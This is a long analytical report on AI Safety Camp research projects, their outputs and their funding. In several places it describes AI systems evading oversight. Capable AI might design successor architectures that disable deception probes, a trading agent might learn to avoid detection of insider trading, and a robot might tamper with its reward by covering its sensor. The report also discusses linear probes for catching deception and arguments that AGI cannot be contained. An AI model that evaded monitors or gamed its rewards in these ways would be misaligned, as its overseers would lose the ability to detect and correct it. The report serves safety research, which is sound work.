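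### Softly maximizing human power

For the 11th edition, Heitzig proposed a different objective for agents, which would softly maximize a measure of people's total long-term power rather than maximize utility. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, he argues against maximizing utility because of Goodhart's curse and because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power for itself at people's expense.

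Power here means, roughly, how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals. To calculate it, the agent needs a model of how people and machines affect each other, and estimates of people's rationality, habits and social norms. It does not need to know people's actual goals. Heitzig and Ram Potham developed such a measure in a 2025 paper, before the edition began.

In a toy version, a person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals they can reach, so each doubling adds one point. Someone in a locked room with one reachable goal has a power of 0, someone who can reach four goals has 2, and someone who can reach eight has 3. Suppose a robot can unlock two doors (power 3), unlock one door (power 2) or leave the room locked (power 0). Under one common form of soft maximization, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power that option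 gives the person. It unlocks both doors about 71 percent of the time, one door 26 percent, and none 4 percent. The robot usually helps, but it does not go to extremes to gain the last fraction of a point.

The design is appealing because an agent that takes power away from people lowers its own score. Heitzig believes the design "might turn out to be inherently safer", and the camp project was to develop it and implement it in software.

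The set of goals is the doubtful part of the design. A measure that counts the goal of poisoning a rival as much as the goal of planting a garden would reward the robot for handing out poison, unless the victims' loss of power outweighed the poisoners' gain. With many people involved, it may well do so, since death ends all of a person's options. But somebody has to choose the goals and decide how to add up different people's power, and these choices reintroduce some of the judgments about human values that the design was meant to avoid. Soft maximization limits the damage from a poor choice, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

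### Mayer and intelligence designed by hand

In his proposal for the 10th AI Safety Camp, Johannes Mayer wanted people to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, rather than train neural networks and then try to understand them, as developers do now. The system would not need to modify itself. Its algorithms would stay fixed and only its model of the world would change, which would make it easier to reason about. People could then give it one narrow but decisive task, such as copying a human mind into a computer.

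This resembles the fixed top level that Demski's reader suggested, but it avoids Demski's objection because the designers would know the algorithm. But somebody has to find the algorithm first. Mayer called this a very hard technical problem but was pretty sure it was solvable.

For the camp, he focused on how a system could find useful structure in its experience, both in how situations change ("grab object" is a useful high-level action) and within a single situation ("tree" is a useful concept). He had two team members, Gustaf Graf and Negar Arj. AI Safety Camp says they worked on efficient modeling and pattern learning in "simple but open ended computable environments", meaning small artificial worlds that follow exact rules but keep producing new situations.

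In a room of 10 by 10 squares with one robot and one crate, there are about 10,000 possible situations, so a system that memorizes the result of moving in each of four directions would have to store about 40,000 cases. A second crate raises this to about four million. A program needs only a few lines for either room if it uses the rules that moving shifts the robot by one square and that crates stay put unless pushed. Mayer wanted an algorithm that discovers such rules by itself. Altair's lookup table has the same weakness as the memorizing system. Both men treat a shorter description as a sign of structure, but Altair wanted to prove something about existing systems, while Mayer wanted to build one.

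In his summary, Mayer promised no particular theorem, program or paper. This is honest for research at such an early stage, and a team of three can change direction without much coordination. But the members have a harder time telling whether they are succeeding. Demski's team could measure its progress against a draft, and Altair's against an inequality with undefined terms, while Mayer's team had to rely on Mayer's own sense of whether an idea was promising.

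### What members could add in 120 hours

The leads saved their teams the step that had taken Gillen's team so long. Demski's team, for example, did not have to work out why an agent might want to rewrite itself. How much members could do depended partly on how developed the theory was. Altair's problem had few definitions, so a physicist with no background in the field could help with basic questions within weeks, but was unlikely to settle any. Demski's problem had a decade of results behind it, so its open questions were more precisely defined, but members had to learn a lot first.

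Demski thought people could approach several of his subgoals as plain mathematics, but said that new tiling theorems require new ideas, and that finding those takes philosophical skill. The need for that skill is probably the main limit on what a newcomer can do in three months. A member can check a proof, find a gap in a draft, work out an example or simplify a definition. Deciding which definitions are worth having takes longer to learn, and in all four projects the lead did most of it.

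Some self-contained problems fit into 120 hours. A reader suggested that Demski take a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, damage its code slightly, and study when the damaged version would choose to repair itself. The work could then move on to larger defects. Altair's problem also has small cases. With three steps of one-bit observations, there are 14 possible observation histories and 2^14, or 16,384, possible behaviors, which a laptop can check one by one. Four steps give about a billion behaviors, which is still manageable, but five give more than four quintillion. A member could test candidate definitions of agent structure on the small cases and discard those that give silly answers. This would not prove the theorem, but it could show that a proposed version is false before the lead tries to prove it.

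The leads mattered even more to whether the work continued than to the mathematics. Demski found funding for 2025 and 2026, so he could hold a meeting every Thursday whether or not the camp was running. Altair had a group that Harwood could join. At least three of the ten members of their two teams (Harwood, Hsia and Malov) kept working on agent foundations with the lead who had taught them. By Demski's count, the number of people working on tiling would triple if two people kept coming to his meetings.

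## Projects that consist of conceptual argument

Members of a conceptual team read, propose distinctions, try them on examples, look for objections and rewrite, rather than completing an inequality or running a program. They usually publish a series of posts or a position paper. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the quality of this work, since readers may like an essay because it is well written or because they already agreed with it.

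A camp team, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025), tried to answer this question in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*. They acknowledged that their work might look unscientific because it had no mathematics or data, and suggested judging a theory partly by its predictions. Big predictions are about things people care about but can't easily observe. Small predictions matter little in themselves, but people can check them, and each one that comes true makes the big ones more plausible.

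They also suggested looking at how a theory's supporters respond to evidence that doesn't fit it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe explained the backward motion of planets by adding circles within circles, called epicycles, which explained little else. A good revision leads to new predictions, makes the theory simpler, and explains why the old version worked as far as it did.

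### Simulator theory

Simulator theory is the view that a language model is best understood as simulating the people and processes that produced its training text. In this view, the characters in the model's output may have goals, but the model itself has none. The idea spread on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety writing appears. LessWrong's *Simulator Theory* links it to "Simulators", a September 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus.

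In the 10th edition, Will Petillo led Sean Herrington, Spencer Ames, Adebayo Mubarak and Can Narin in comparing this view with two more familiar ones. Petillo (2025) wrote in *Simulators vs Agents* that much of the technology industry treats AI as a tool that is dangerous only if people misuse it, while many safety arguments treat it as an agent with its own goals.

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* defines each term by the shortest good description of the thing, which is the outcomes an agent aims for, what a user can do with a tool, or the rules of the system a simulator models. A team member explained the difference between an agent and a simulation of one with two chess programs. One learns to imitate grandmasters, so it also makes mistakes where a grandmaster probably would. The other, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by trial and error to win, and tries to win from every position. The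 team called the imitator a simulation of an agent and AlphaZero an agent.

The team thought current chatbots were a mixture. Training on text produces a simulator, and later training that rewards preferred answers adds some agency.

*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* rated the risk of misalignment as high for agents and mild to moderate for simulators, and said that tools shift the problem to their users. It argued from Goodhart's law that an agent optimizing an incomplete list of values will sacrifice whatever is missing. A simulated character may be less extreme because it gets its goals from a model that has already learned a wide range of human values.

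The team's example was a system that trades stocks. Developers could penalize an agent for insider trading, but only when they detect it, so the agent may learn to avoid detection. A simulator would act as its character would. A decent character would mostly refuse to break the law, but might give in if the company pushed hard enough, as some people do.

A reader objected that people are not aligned with each other either, so a good simulation of a person would not automatically want what its user wants. A team member agreed and admitted that the post had come to use "alignment" to mean something closer to understanding and internalizing human values. This was a serious mistake, because a con artist also understands other people's values very well. Another reader disliked the "vs" in the series title, since a model that imitates people will simulate agents, but after reading further concluded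 that the disagreement was basically about terminology.

The results are mixed by the team's own tests. Petillo and colleagues listed three big predictions: language models are less likely to pursue alien goals than people who see them as agents expect, misuse and poor steering may be worse problems than people thought, and both depend on how developers train the models. For small predictions, they wrote only that further research was needed, although one of their guesses could have served as one. They had guessed that simulation takes place mainly in the earlier layers of a network and agent-like processing in the later ones, which interpretability researchers could investigate.

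The team also acknowledged that adding agency from later training might look like an epicycle, but defended it on the grounds that real systems rarely fit pure categories. The addition does explain why the original theory suited models trained only on text. But it complicates the theory, and if the mixture can have any proportions, it is hard to think of behavior that would count against the theory.

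Jeremy Gillen's experience is a reason for caution. Gillen, who led the first soft optimization team, had argued that a language model with only a little extra training would remain a simulator and therefore probably be safe. He also said this in a talk to people learning about alignment. He later called the argument wrong in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, blaming ideas circulating at the time and his own eagerness to update on the best current technology. Petillo's team was more careful, warning that extra training could erode a simulator's broad values.

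Some of the missing evidence may have come from elsewhere. In early 2025, researchers around Owain Evans found that a model they trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Supporters of simulator theory say the training made a malicious character more likely. This explanation fits the result well, but Evans's group did not set out to test the theory and was surprised by the result. One supporter says he predicted something similar more than a year earlier, which would be stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact.

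### Wise AI advisors

In the 10th edition, Chris Leong's team argued that AI development may speed itself up, and that people will gain abilities they cannot handle if they do not become wiser at a similar rate. Leong, Matt Hampton, Chris Cooper and Richard Kroon examined whether this made AI wisdom a necessary research direction, and proposed next steps.

Leong's own role also changed when he moved from training an advisor by imitation to building a subfield for wise advisors. In a comment on an AI Safety Camp fundraising page, he wrote that he had realized he should use his background in movement building rather than only try to make research progress himself.

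Leong credited the team with finding valuable texts he would not otherwise have read, and with ideas he would never have considered. Newcomers could usually contribute less to the agent-foundations projects, where leads did most of the work of choosing definitions. Leong also thought leading the project might have helped him get a fellowship and meetings with prominent effective altruists, though he said there was no way to know. He was commenting in support of a fundraiser, but he criticized the camp's selection of projects in the same thread, so he was probably not just being polite.

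It is less clear whether the change of direction improved the research. Under the original plan, the team could have trained an advisor and asked judges to compare its advice with an ordinary model's. A proposed subfield succeeds if other people join it, which may take years and would not show that its founders were right. The argument also supports the need for wisdom better than it supports the solution. Someone who accepts that people need more wisdom can still doubt that developers can train it into a machine, or that the people in charge would listen, since a reckless executive might choose an advisor that agrees with him.

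### Substrate-flexible risk

Matt Farr had already written a position paper when the 11th edition began, so his team's task was to make its argument more rigorous. Some methods for understanding and controlling AI depend on the "substrate", such as a model's architecture. Farr worries that as AI systems become more capable and take on more responsibility, they will have more ways to evade these methods, for example by proposing new architectures that people find harder to interpret.

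Suppose a developer monitors a model with a probe, a small classifier that checks the activity of one layer for signs of deception. If the model helps to design a successor with no corresponding layer, the probe is useless, even though nobody has attacked it. If each redesign had a 10 percent chance of disabling the monitoring, the chance that at least one of ten redesigns would do so is 65 percent. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether developers retest their methods after every change and delay the new system if the methods fail, which a company in a race might not do.

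Farr presented the work at several venues, and the Tokyo AI Safety Conference accepted an earlier version of the paper in 2025. In his summary for AI Safety Camp, he quoted the surprised reaction of Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher who had not thought of the threat, and said that a growing list of experienced researchers agreed with him. He expected a more rigorous version to change the minds of a few notable people. These reactions are some evidence that the idea is new and weaker evidence that it is right.

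He planned to develop the fourth section of the paper, whose arguments he described as "lightly evidenced", mainly by formalizing them and then working out how to test them empirically. Members who preferred policy could study what the threat meant for regulation. A formal version would have to define a substrate and say how much the substrate can change before a safety method fails. Even without a theorem, an experimenter could use these definitions to decide what to vary. A team that failed to formalize the argument could still publish a clearer version of it.

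Farr's project shared some meetings and people with two others connected to the researcher Sahil. Groundless (2025), which recruited for all three, presented them as parallel tracks. Sahil co-led "Autostructures" in the 10th edition with 16 participants, one of whom, Kuil Schoneveld, led it in the 11th. Its members think that risks such as deception or power can't be given fixed definitions, so instead of publishing one mathematical model, researchers should let AI turn informal ideas into a formalism suited to each context. The team designed interfaces on this principle, then worked on tools for extracting, combining, modifying and sharing formal models. In "AI 2037", Sahil explored the claim that AI will keep struggling with "integrity" for some time, even as it becomes more intelligent, and saw hallucinations and silly mistakes as signs of this. He advised people to consider applying if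 they found the proposal's unusual style engaging, which probably attracted members who were already sympathetic. Few research programs would accept either project, but the organizers ask only for reasonable and consistent assumptions. "AI 2037" is easier to check than "Autostructures", because its participants were supposed to contribute specific bets and forecasts, while it is hard to know when a formalism that can change with every context has failed.

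### The dispute over uncontainable AI

Remmelt Ellen's project in the 10th edition aimed at a mathematical proof, but it started from a conceptual argument by Forrest Landry, whom Ellen describes as a former Pentagon engineer. They claim that people cannot control artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe, and that it would eventually cause human extinction.

The argument starts from the claim that a more intelligent system needs more components, and that their possible interactions multiply faster than the components do. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000, not counting larger groups or contact with the outside world. A control system can detect and correct only some of the effects. Ellen argued in a discussion under *The Control Problem* that safety requires feedback loops that measure and correct effects, but that nobody can fully measure or model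 a machine's interactions with the world. Something like natural selection then acts on the uncorrected effects, favoring those that help the machinery persist, whether or not they are good for people.

The weakest step in Landry and Ellen's argument is the move from AI having effects that escape control to those effects killing everyone. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules, because the details average out. They need to explain why the uncontrolled effects of AI would accumulate rather than average out, and why nobody would notice in time.

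The "hashiness" model is a toy model meant to make the gap in control precise. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different string. For a good hash function, the best known way to find an input that gives a desired kind of output is to try inputs one after another. The more an AI system resembles a hash function, the harder it is for a controller to find conditions that keep the system's behavior acceptable.

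Suppose a fraction *f* of a system's possible outputs is safe for people. If the system is perfectly hashy, a controller that tries *k* inputs finds a safe output with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If half of the outputs are safe, ten attempts will find a safe one 99.9 percent of the time. If one in a million is safe, even a million attempts will find one only about 63 percent of the time. But if the outputs are in order, like the words in a dictionary, the controller can find a safe one among a million in about 20 steps by halving the search range each time. The conclusion depends on how hashy AI is and how small the safe target is. Ellen said the model should demonstrate uncontainability under conservative assumptions about both.

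The analogy is also open to doubt, because the length of a typical hash function's output is known in advance, even though nobody can predict the output itself without running the function. Engineers may similarly be able to limit what a system can do without predicting its behavior. Ellen would presumably answer that a machine acting in the open world has no such fixed limits, so the dispute again depends on the conceptual argument.

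In the proposal *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Ellen invited members to construct the proof themselves or to help Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future, find proof methods and check the mathematics. Each member would first write up the argument in their own words so that Landry could correct misunderstandings. They would then meet Sandberg for a day at a whiteboard in Oxford or Stockholm, and afterwards draft one or more papers. Ellen warned that explaining a model of uncontainability to Sandberg, who is unusually quick to understand new fields, had taken eight hours of conversation.

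Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu joined, with Landry as supervisor and Sandberg as research lead. In its summary of the results, AI Safety Camp described the project as a first, exploratory step toward finding out which parameters matter for controlling an agent and how fast the necessary resources grow with them. The summary left open whether the growth was linear, exponential or marked by sudden jumps, and whether control had any theoretical basis. The proposal had aimed to prove that control was impossible, but AI Safety Camp does not claim such a proof in its summary.

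The harshest critics consider Landry's argument crankery. One researcher wrote that the whole scientific community would probably agree, which Ellen called somewhat hyperbolic. During the argument over the camp's funding, Thomas Kwa put the probability that it is crankery at more than 90 percent, though he said he did not understand the reasoning and that if alignment was impossible, it was probably for a completely different reason.

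Ellen replied that critics were judging on surface impressions. He said that new scientific ideas have often looked strange to insiders, and asked critics to consider the implications of even a 5 percent chance that the argument was sound, since a sound argument would change what the whole field should do. He said he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof, only that Landry had reasoned in a formal notation of his own. But he admitted that some of the posts he had shared were too unpolished and had made matters worse.

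He was right that some critics had not examined the argument, but at least one had tried. That critic read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent, but oddly worded and far too confident. The critic also scanned a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics, which uses words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual ways, and could make no sense of it. A critic can reasonably stop there. The appeal to a 5 percent chance does not help much, because it applies to many other strange arguments that nobody has time to study.

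Ellen also asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Sandberg's interest is a reason to take the model seriously, but he may think it is worth formalizing without accepting the conclusion. Ellen himself had warned critics against relying on prestige.

A short formal model is the best answer to this kind of dispute, because outsiders can check it without reading the book. But a critic who had read the research proposal expected the theorem to resemble Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, since they choose which ones to build. If the critic is right, the theorem could be correct but show little about the systems people would deploy.

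### Essays compared with theorems

Conceptual projects take less preparation to join than mathematical ones. If four members of a team of five each need ten hours of extra reading instead of forty hours of mathematics, then under the rough budget the team has 290 hours left for research instead of 170. Leong's members brought him ideas as well as help, and Herrington led his own project in the next edition, which mapped the assumptions that arguments for human extinction require. Landry's argument is an exception because its background takes so long to learn.

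Conceptual teams are also more likely to finish something. Petillo's team published six posts, the first on May 12, 2025, more than two weeks after the program ended, and the last on July 8, about six months after the opening weekend. This is still quick compared with proving a new theorem, and the team could easily divide the work remotely because all of it was text.

Errors in conceptual arguments can go uncorrected for longer than errors in proofs. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof can point to the line, and the author usually has to fix it or withdraw the claim. Conceptual teams depend on readers who care enough to object, and Petillo's team had few. Five months after the first post, the series had 15 comments, none on the last three posts. The most useful one concerned a mistake about the meaning of "alignment" that an outside reader could have caught in a draft.

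Formalizing an argument helps with only part of this problem. Farr and Ellen both wanted more mathematics, but someone still has to judge whether the definitions fit real AI systems, and newcomers are least prepared to do that. Forecasts may be a better check for most conceptual teams. The camp could ask each lead to include in the proposal one small prediction and the name of a skeptic who has agreed to read a draft in March, while the team still has time to change its mind.

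## Output and follow-on funding of theoretical and empirical teams

Almost every camp team makes something public, but often it is only a short talk. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), which the organizers published on September 5, more than four months after the projects ended, lists 27 of the 10th edition's 32 projects, with links to whatever each team released. The organizers don't explain why they left out the other five, which include one theoretical project, the proposal to train AI systems on feedback from an information market.

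The table groups the 27 projects by kind. A project counts once in every column where it has at least one item.

| Kind of project | Projects | Paper | Post or other document | Software | Talk | Only a talk | Nothing listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conceptual | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical | 15 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Policy and campaigning | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
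| Total | 27 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 26 | 4 | 1 |

Reports, posters and websites count as documents, and slides count as part of a talk, though two of the empirical teams' documents may be slides. Most of the talks were short presentations at MAISU, an online unconference (a conference whose participants set the program). The team with nothing listed ran a campaign in San Francisco, though it published short videos and tweets.

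By this count, theoretical teams did at least as well as empirical ones. All four released something besides a talk, compared with 12 of the 15 empirical teams. They were also smaller, as the organizers name 16 people on the four theoretical teams and 105 on the 15 empirical ones. That is one paper per 16 people in theory and one per 35 in empirical work, or one per 21 if we count two more empirical teams that seem to have written papers the organizers did not list as outputs. With so few papers, one more or less would change the comparison. The empirical headcount also includes the largest team, whose 23 people released only an intermediate report.

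The four papers are also not directly comparable. Abram Demski had drafted the theoretical one before his team formed. One of the empirical papers is a survey of representation engineering (detecting and editing concepts such as honesty inside a language model), by a team that had originally proposed to test the safety of language models in several languages. The theoretical documents vary even more. Remmelt Ellen's team presented a poster at a conference on AI control and then held a workshop on the limits of control, Johannes Mayer's team has a website, and Matthias Mayer's has a "work-out". None of these necessarily contains a new result.

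Some results are missing because nobody has written them up. For example, Benjamin Kolb's soft optimization team reported that its methods beat the standard method in both tests, but the organizers link only to the talk.

AI Safety Camp has published summaries of the plans of the 11th edition's teams, but no list of what they produced seems to have appeared by early October 2026, more than five months after the edition ended, so it is too early to compare the two editions.

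### Two empirical teams

Empirical teams can produce papers quickly. Shivam Raval, Gerard Boxo, Ryan Socha and Daniel Yoo wanted to work on AI control, meaning methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Because experiments in this field require a lot of infrastructure, they started with the smaller question of whether a linear probe can detect deception in a language model. They began in early January 2025 and submitted a paper to a workshop about six weeks later.

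When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *x*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *c*.

Researchers find the weights by giving a computer many examples labeled honest or deceptive. The main alternative is to have another language model judge whether the text is deceptive. Raval's team found that probes were competitive with such a judge. A probe also takes much less compute to run, and it may detect deception that leaves no trace in the text. But it can only learn the kinds of deception in its examples, so it might miss new kinds.

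The AI safety organization Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in a paper at about the same time, which makes the result more credible but less original. The team spent the next two months comparing types of probe, checking how much the results depended on how it filtered the data, and using the deception features to steer models. It then started building a new test setting for AI control and received free computing time from a pilot program.

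If the four members worked ten hours a week, the workshop paper took six person-weeks. They may well have worked more before the deadline, but they had little to invent because the method, the models and the standard of comparison already existed. Jeremy Gillen's soft optimization team had 12 to 15 person-weeks and spent most of them finding the right question.

The other team asked whether larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem says

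new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a model considers two authors equally likely to have written a letter, and considers a certain phrase four times as likely from the first author. After reading the phrase, it should give the first author odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If it gives 60 percent, its odds are only 1.5 to 1, so it has updated too little by its own standards.

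Sohaib Imran, Ihor Kendiukhov, Matthew Broerman, Aditya Thomas and Riccardo Campanella devised a measure of this consistency, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and an accompanying dataset. They applied it to models from five families that had only been pretrained, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They compared the scores with each model's size, amount of training data and results on common benchmarks, and found evidence that larger and more capable models are more coherent. They released a paper and their code.

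Size, data and benchmark results usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from existing models which of the three makes a model more coherent. Coherence is also different from accuracy. A model that wrongly treats a phrase as typical of one author can apply Bayes' theorem perfectly and still attribute it to the wrong person. Gillen's team got stuck on the related question of where an agent's starting beliefs should come from, while Imran's team could publish without answering it.

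Imran had earlier worked on a conceptual project in the 8th edition with Robert Kralisch, now an organizer. It examined "positive attractors", a proposed framework for alignment research. In its summary for *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the team concluded that people might need to do more to ensure good research practice before it could recommend positive attractors as a major framework. Such a conclusion can save others time, but it does not show up in a count of papers.

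### Follow-on grants

The organizers also list grants to projects that started at the camp. In its January 2025 appeal, AI Safety Camp put the total at $1.4 million. The individual grants add up to $1,378,000 and went to 11 teams.

| Kind of project | Teams, editions and grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Modelling Cooperation (3rd), $240,000; Modularity (6th), $125,000; Bounded Rationality (1st), $30,000 | $395,000 | 28.7% |
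| Conceptual | AGI Inherent Non-Safety (7th), $305,000 | $305,000 | 22.1% |
| Empirical | Multi-Objective Alignment (5th), $46,000; Language Models as Tools for Alignment (6th), $10,000; Survey (4th), $5,000; Pessimistic Agents (5th), $3,000 | $64,000 | 4.6% |
| Policy and campaigning | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI (8th), $594,000; Data Disclosure (9th), $10,000; VAISU, an online unconference (9th), $10,000 | $614,000 | 44.6% |

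Empirical teams received less than 5 percent of the follow-on funding, although they made up about half of the projects in recent editions. Theoretical and conceptual teams together received just over half of the funding, but a few large grants determine these totals.

The policy team received 43 percent of the known grant money, Ellen and Forrest Landry's work on uncontainable AI 22 percent, Modelling Cooperation 17 percent, Modularity 9 percent and Bounded Rationality 2 percent. The 11 funded teams received an average of $125,000 each, but the median was $30,000. Nine of them came from the first eight editions, which had 74 teams, so the organizers know of grants to about one in eight teams from those editions.

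The shares also depend on how one classifies Modelling Cooperation. It counts as theoretical because its team built a formal mathematical model, which they then turned into software. Classifying it as policy, based on its subject, would lower theory's share from 29 to 11 percent. Bounded Rationality counts as theoretical based only on its name.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its program for small, quick grants provided $715,000, or 52 percent of the funding, including all the funding for work on uncontainable AI. The grants show that the fund considered the argument worth pursuing, but they are much weaker evidence of what researchers in general think, and several dismissed it as crankery.

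The policy team had broader support. It received $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, which never funded the camp itself, another $200,000 from a second fund, $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $10,000 from a network of donors. The team became AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards for AI. One of its members, Ariel Gil, wrote in support of the camp that without it he would probably have started working full-time in the field at least a year later, and that the European Union's standards then close to completion would have been "a lot weaker". Gil has an interest in saying so, but four separate funders also thought the work was worth supporting. He added that projects are easier to fund after some initial results. This helps theoretical teams less, because their initial results are often a list of terms that still need to be defined.

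Counting grants also leaves out a lot of successful work. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, the camp's best-known theoretical paper, led to no grant on the list, and neither did the 5th edition's paper on goal misgeneralization, probably the camp's best-known empirical one. People who have a university place or a job can finish a paper without a grant. A grant mostly indicates that someone needed a salary to continue and that a funder agreed to pay it.

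The list is also incomplete. The organizers find out about grants from public records and from alumni who write to them, and at first they missed the Modularity team's grant. The list ends before the 10th edition, so it leaves out any funding that edition's teams later received.

### The Modularity team

The Modularity team's work on a theoretical question led to a grant, although the team did not answer the question during the camp. In the 6th edition, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall asked why a selection process, such as evolution or neural network training, would produce modular systems. The parts of a modular system have many internal connections and few connections to each other, like the organs of a body.

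Modularity matters for safety because people could study a modular network one part at a time. A team in the 5th edition had already tried to find modules by experiment. It grouped neurons by how similarly they behaved, then tested whether the groups had separate functions, but ran out of time before combining the pieces. It also warned that a modular network is not necessarily easier to understand. Bushnaq's team asked the more basic question of when modules should exist.

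The team used John Wentworth's idea of a "selection theorem", a result about what structure a selection process tends to produce. (Alex Altair's agent structure problem has the same form, with agents in place of modules.) The team first reviewed explanations of modularity from biology, where it is common. One is that connections use resources. Connecting each of 100 neurons to every other takes 4,950 connections, but two separate groups of 50 need only 2,450. Selection for fewer connections therefore favors modules, provided they can do the job.

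Another explanation is that goals change. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits in a computer simulation. Each circuit had four inputs. It had to check whether exactly one of the first two was on, do the same for the last two, and combine the answers. Sometimes it had to report whether both answers were yes, and sometimes whether at least one was. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between these goals, the circuits evolved separate parts for the two pairs, because a modular circuit could adapt by changing only how it combined the answers. With a fixed goal, the circuits usually didn't evolve separate parts.

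It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. Their training doesn't usually penalize each connection, and a language model's training objective stays the same, although the text it has to predict varies enormously. The team published an introduction to the project, the review of biological theories, a list of ten experiments it hoped others would run, and a post on how to define modularity. None of these posts contains the theorem the team was looking for. Publishing the list was a sensible way for a small theoretical team to end a project, because people with more computing power could continue the work.

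The Long-Term Future Fund then gave the team $125,000, and Bushnaq said further grants related to the project followed. He went on to work on interpretability at Apollo Research. In early 2024, he said the camp research still influenced Apollo's work and that the project was "basically still continuing" there. He also said, more cautiously, that Apollo's interpretability agenda had some relationship with ideas he had developed at the camp. He thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp.

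Bushnaq was trying to help the camp survive and had given it €5,000 himself, so he was not a neutral witness, but his claim about the research can be partly checked. Later in 2024, he and colleagues at Apollo published a paper on "degeneracy", which means that a network's parameters can often be changed in many ways without changing what the network does. More settings produce degenerate solutions, so training is more likely to find them. The paper gives a heuristic argument that modular networks are more degenerate, which would make training more likely to produce them. This is a possible answer to the question from the camp two years earlier, though it is still not a theorem.

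### The dispute over publication

Bushnaq's team would have looked unproductive to anyone who counted papers, as Thomas Kwa did in January 2024, when the camp was asking the public for money. Kwa noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two had appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. He thought this was a poor rate for a camp with 52 participants in its most recent edition, especially since the 7th and 8th editions had both had time to publish. He was mainly worried that the camp had become worse as stronger programs appeared.

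Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers in total since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped. The counts support him, since six papers from 2018 to 2021 is 1.5 a year, or three expected in the next two years. If papers appear at random at that rate, there is a 42 percent chance of getting two or fewer. Kwa also seems to have dated papers by their first public version, since the one on goal misgeneralization appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2022. The page also omitted a paper on language-model-like networks that solve mazes, which a team from the 8th edition had posted a month before he wrote.

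The organizers disputed this measure. Ellen said the camp did not try to get participants into selective journals or conferences, so the papers were incidental. He argued that most groundbreaking safety research had not first appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and pointed to about 50 outputs from past camps, including posts. Linda Linsefors said most of the camp's value came from what participants learned, and that many had published a lot since.

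Kwa answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly written and of some minimum quality, and that conferences let newcomers meet experienced researchers. He has a point, especially about theory, since someone who has proved a theorem in a small online team probably needs a competent referee more than someone whose experiment others can rerun. Posts also cannot simply substitute for papers. For example, Adam Shimi's team in the 4th edition published a series of posts on what it means for a system to be directed toward a goal, and three of its four members continued after the camp. Ellen thought Shimi would probably have written about as much without the camp, since he was already working on the subject.

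Ellen did accept papers as a "sanity check", saying it would be concerning if papers, grants and jobs had declined in later editions relative to the editions' size. The number of papers has not obviously declined since then. A year after Kwa's criticism, AI Safety Camp could also point to the 9th edition's paper on representation noising, which NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences, had accepted in 2024. The 10th edition produced at least four papers, but it had many more participants than the editions Kwa had in mind.

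The kind of paper has changed more than the number of papers. In the same appeal, the organizers highlighted seven papers. Two are theoretical, from the first two camps, four are empirical, from the 5th, 6th and 9th, and one is about policy. The theoretical paper from the first camp is on Newcomblike environments. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, from the second camp, concerns a learning agent whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, such as a cleaning robot that gets a huge reward whenever it covers its own sensor.

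An agent generally cannot tell a false reward from a true one, but it may be able to if true rewards change gradually between neighboring situations and false ones stand out as spikes. If a robot receives rewards of 2, 3, 3, 50 and 4 as it crosses a room, the 50 is suspicious. The team proved that an agent can solve the problem if the corruption is spiky enough, described an algorithm for finding the corrupt situations, and tested it in two small simulated worlds. The assumption is demanding, since some ways of cheating could raise the reward smoothly, but it gives a precise condition under which the problem is solvable. A team from the third camp wrote a partly theoretical paper classifying the ways an agent that is part of its own environment can tamper with its reward. The organizers left it off the short list.

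Most of the camp's recent papers are empirical, with a few exceptions such as Demski's paper and the 2024 paper on aspiration-based agents by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues. One reason for the shift may be that participants in 2018 had no capable language models to test. Another may be that the early teams spent ten days in the same house, though they did most of their writing after they went home.

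Counting papers soon after an edition is particularly unfair to theory. The team from the first camp started work in April 2018, released its Newcomblike paper in December 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS a year later. It took 32 months to release a first version, while Raval's team took six weeks. When Kwa wrote, the 8th edition had been over for about seven months, so a theoretical team working at the first team's pace would still have been almost two years from a paper. However, NeurIPS gave the Newcomblike paper a spotlight presentation, which it reserves for a small share of accepted papers. This is a reason to doubt that leading conferences reject good theory from the camp out of prejudice.

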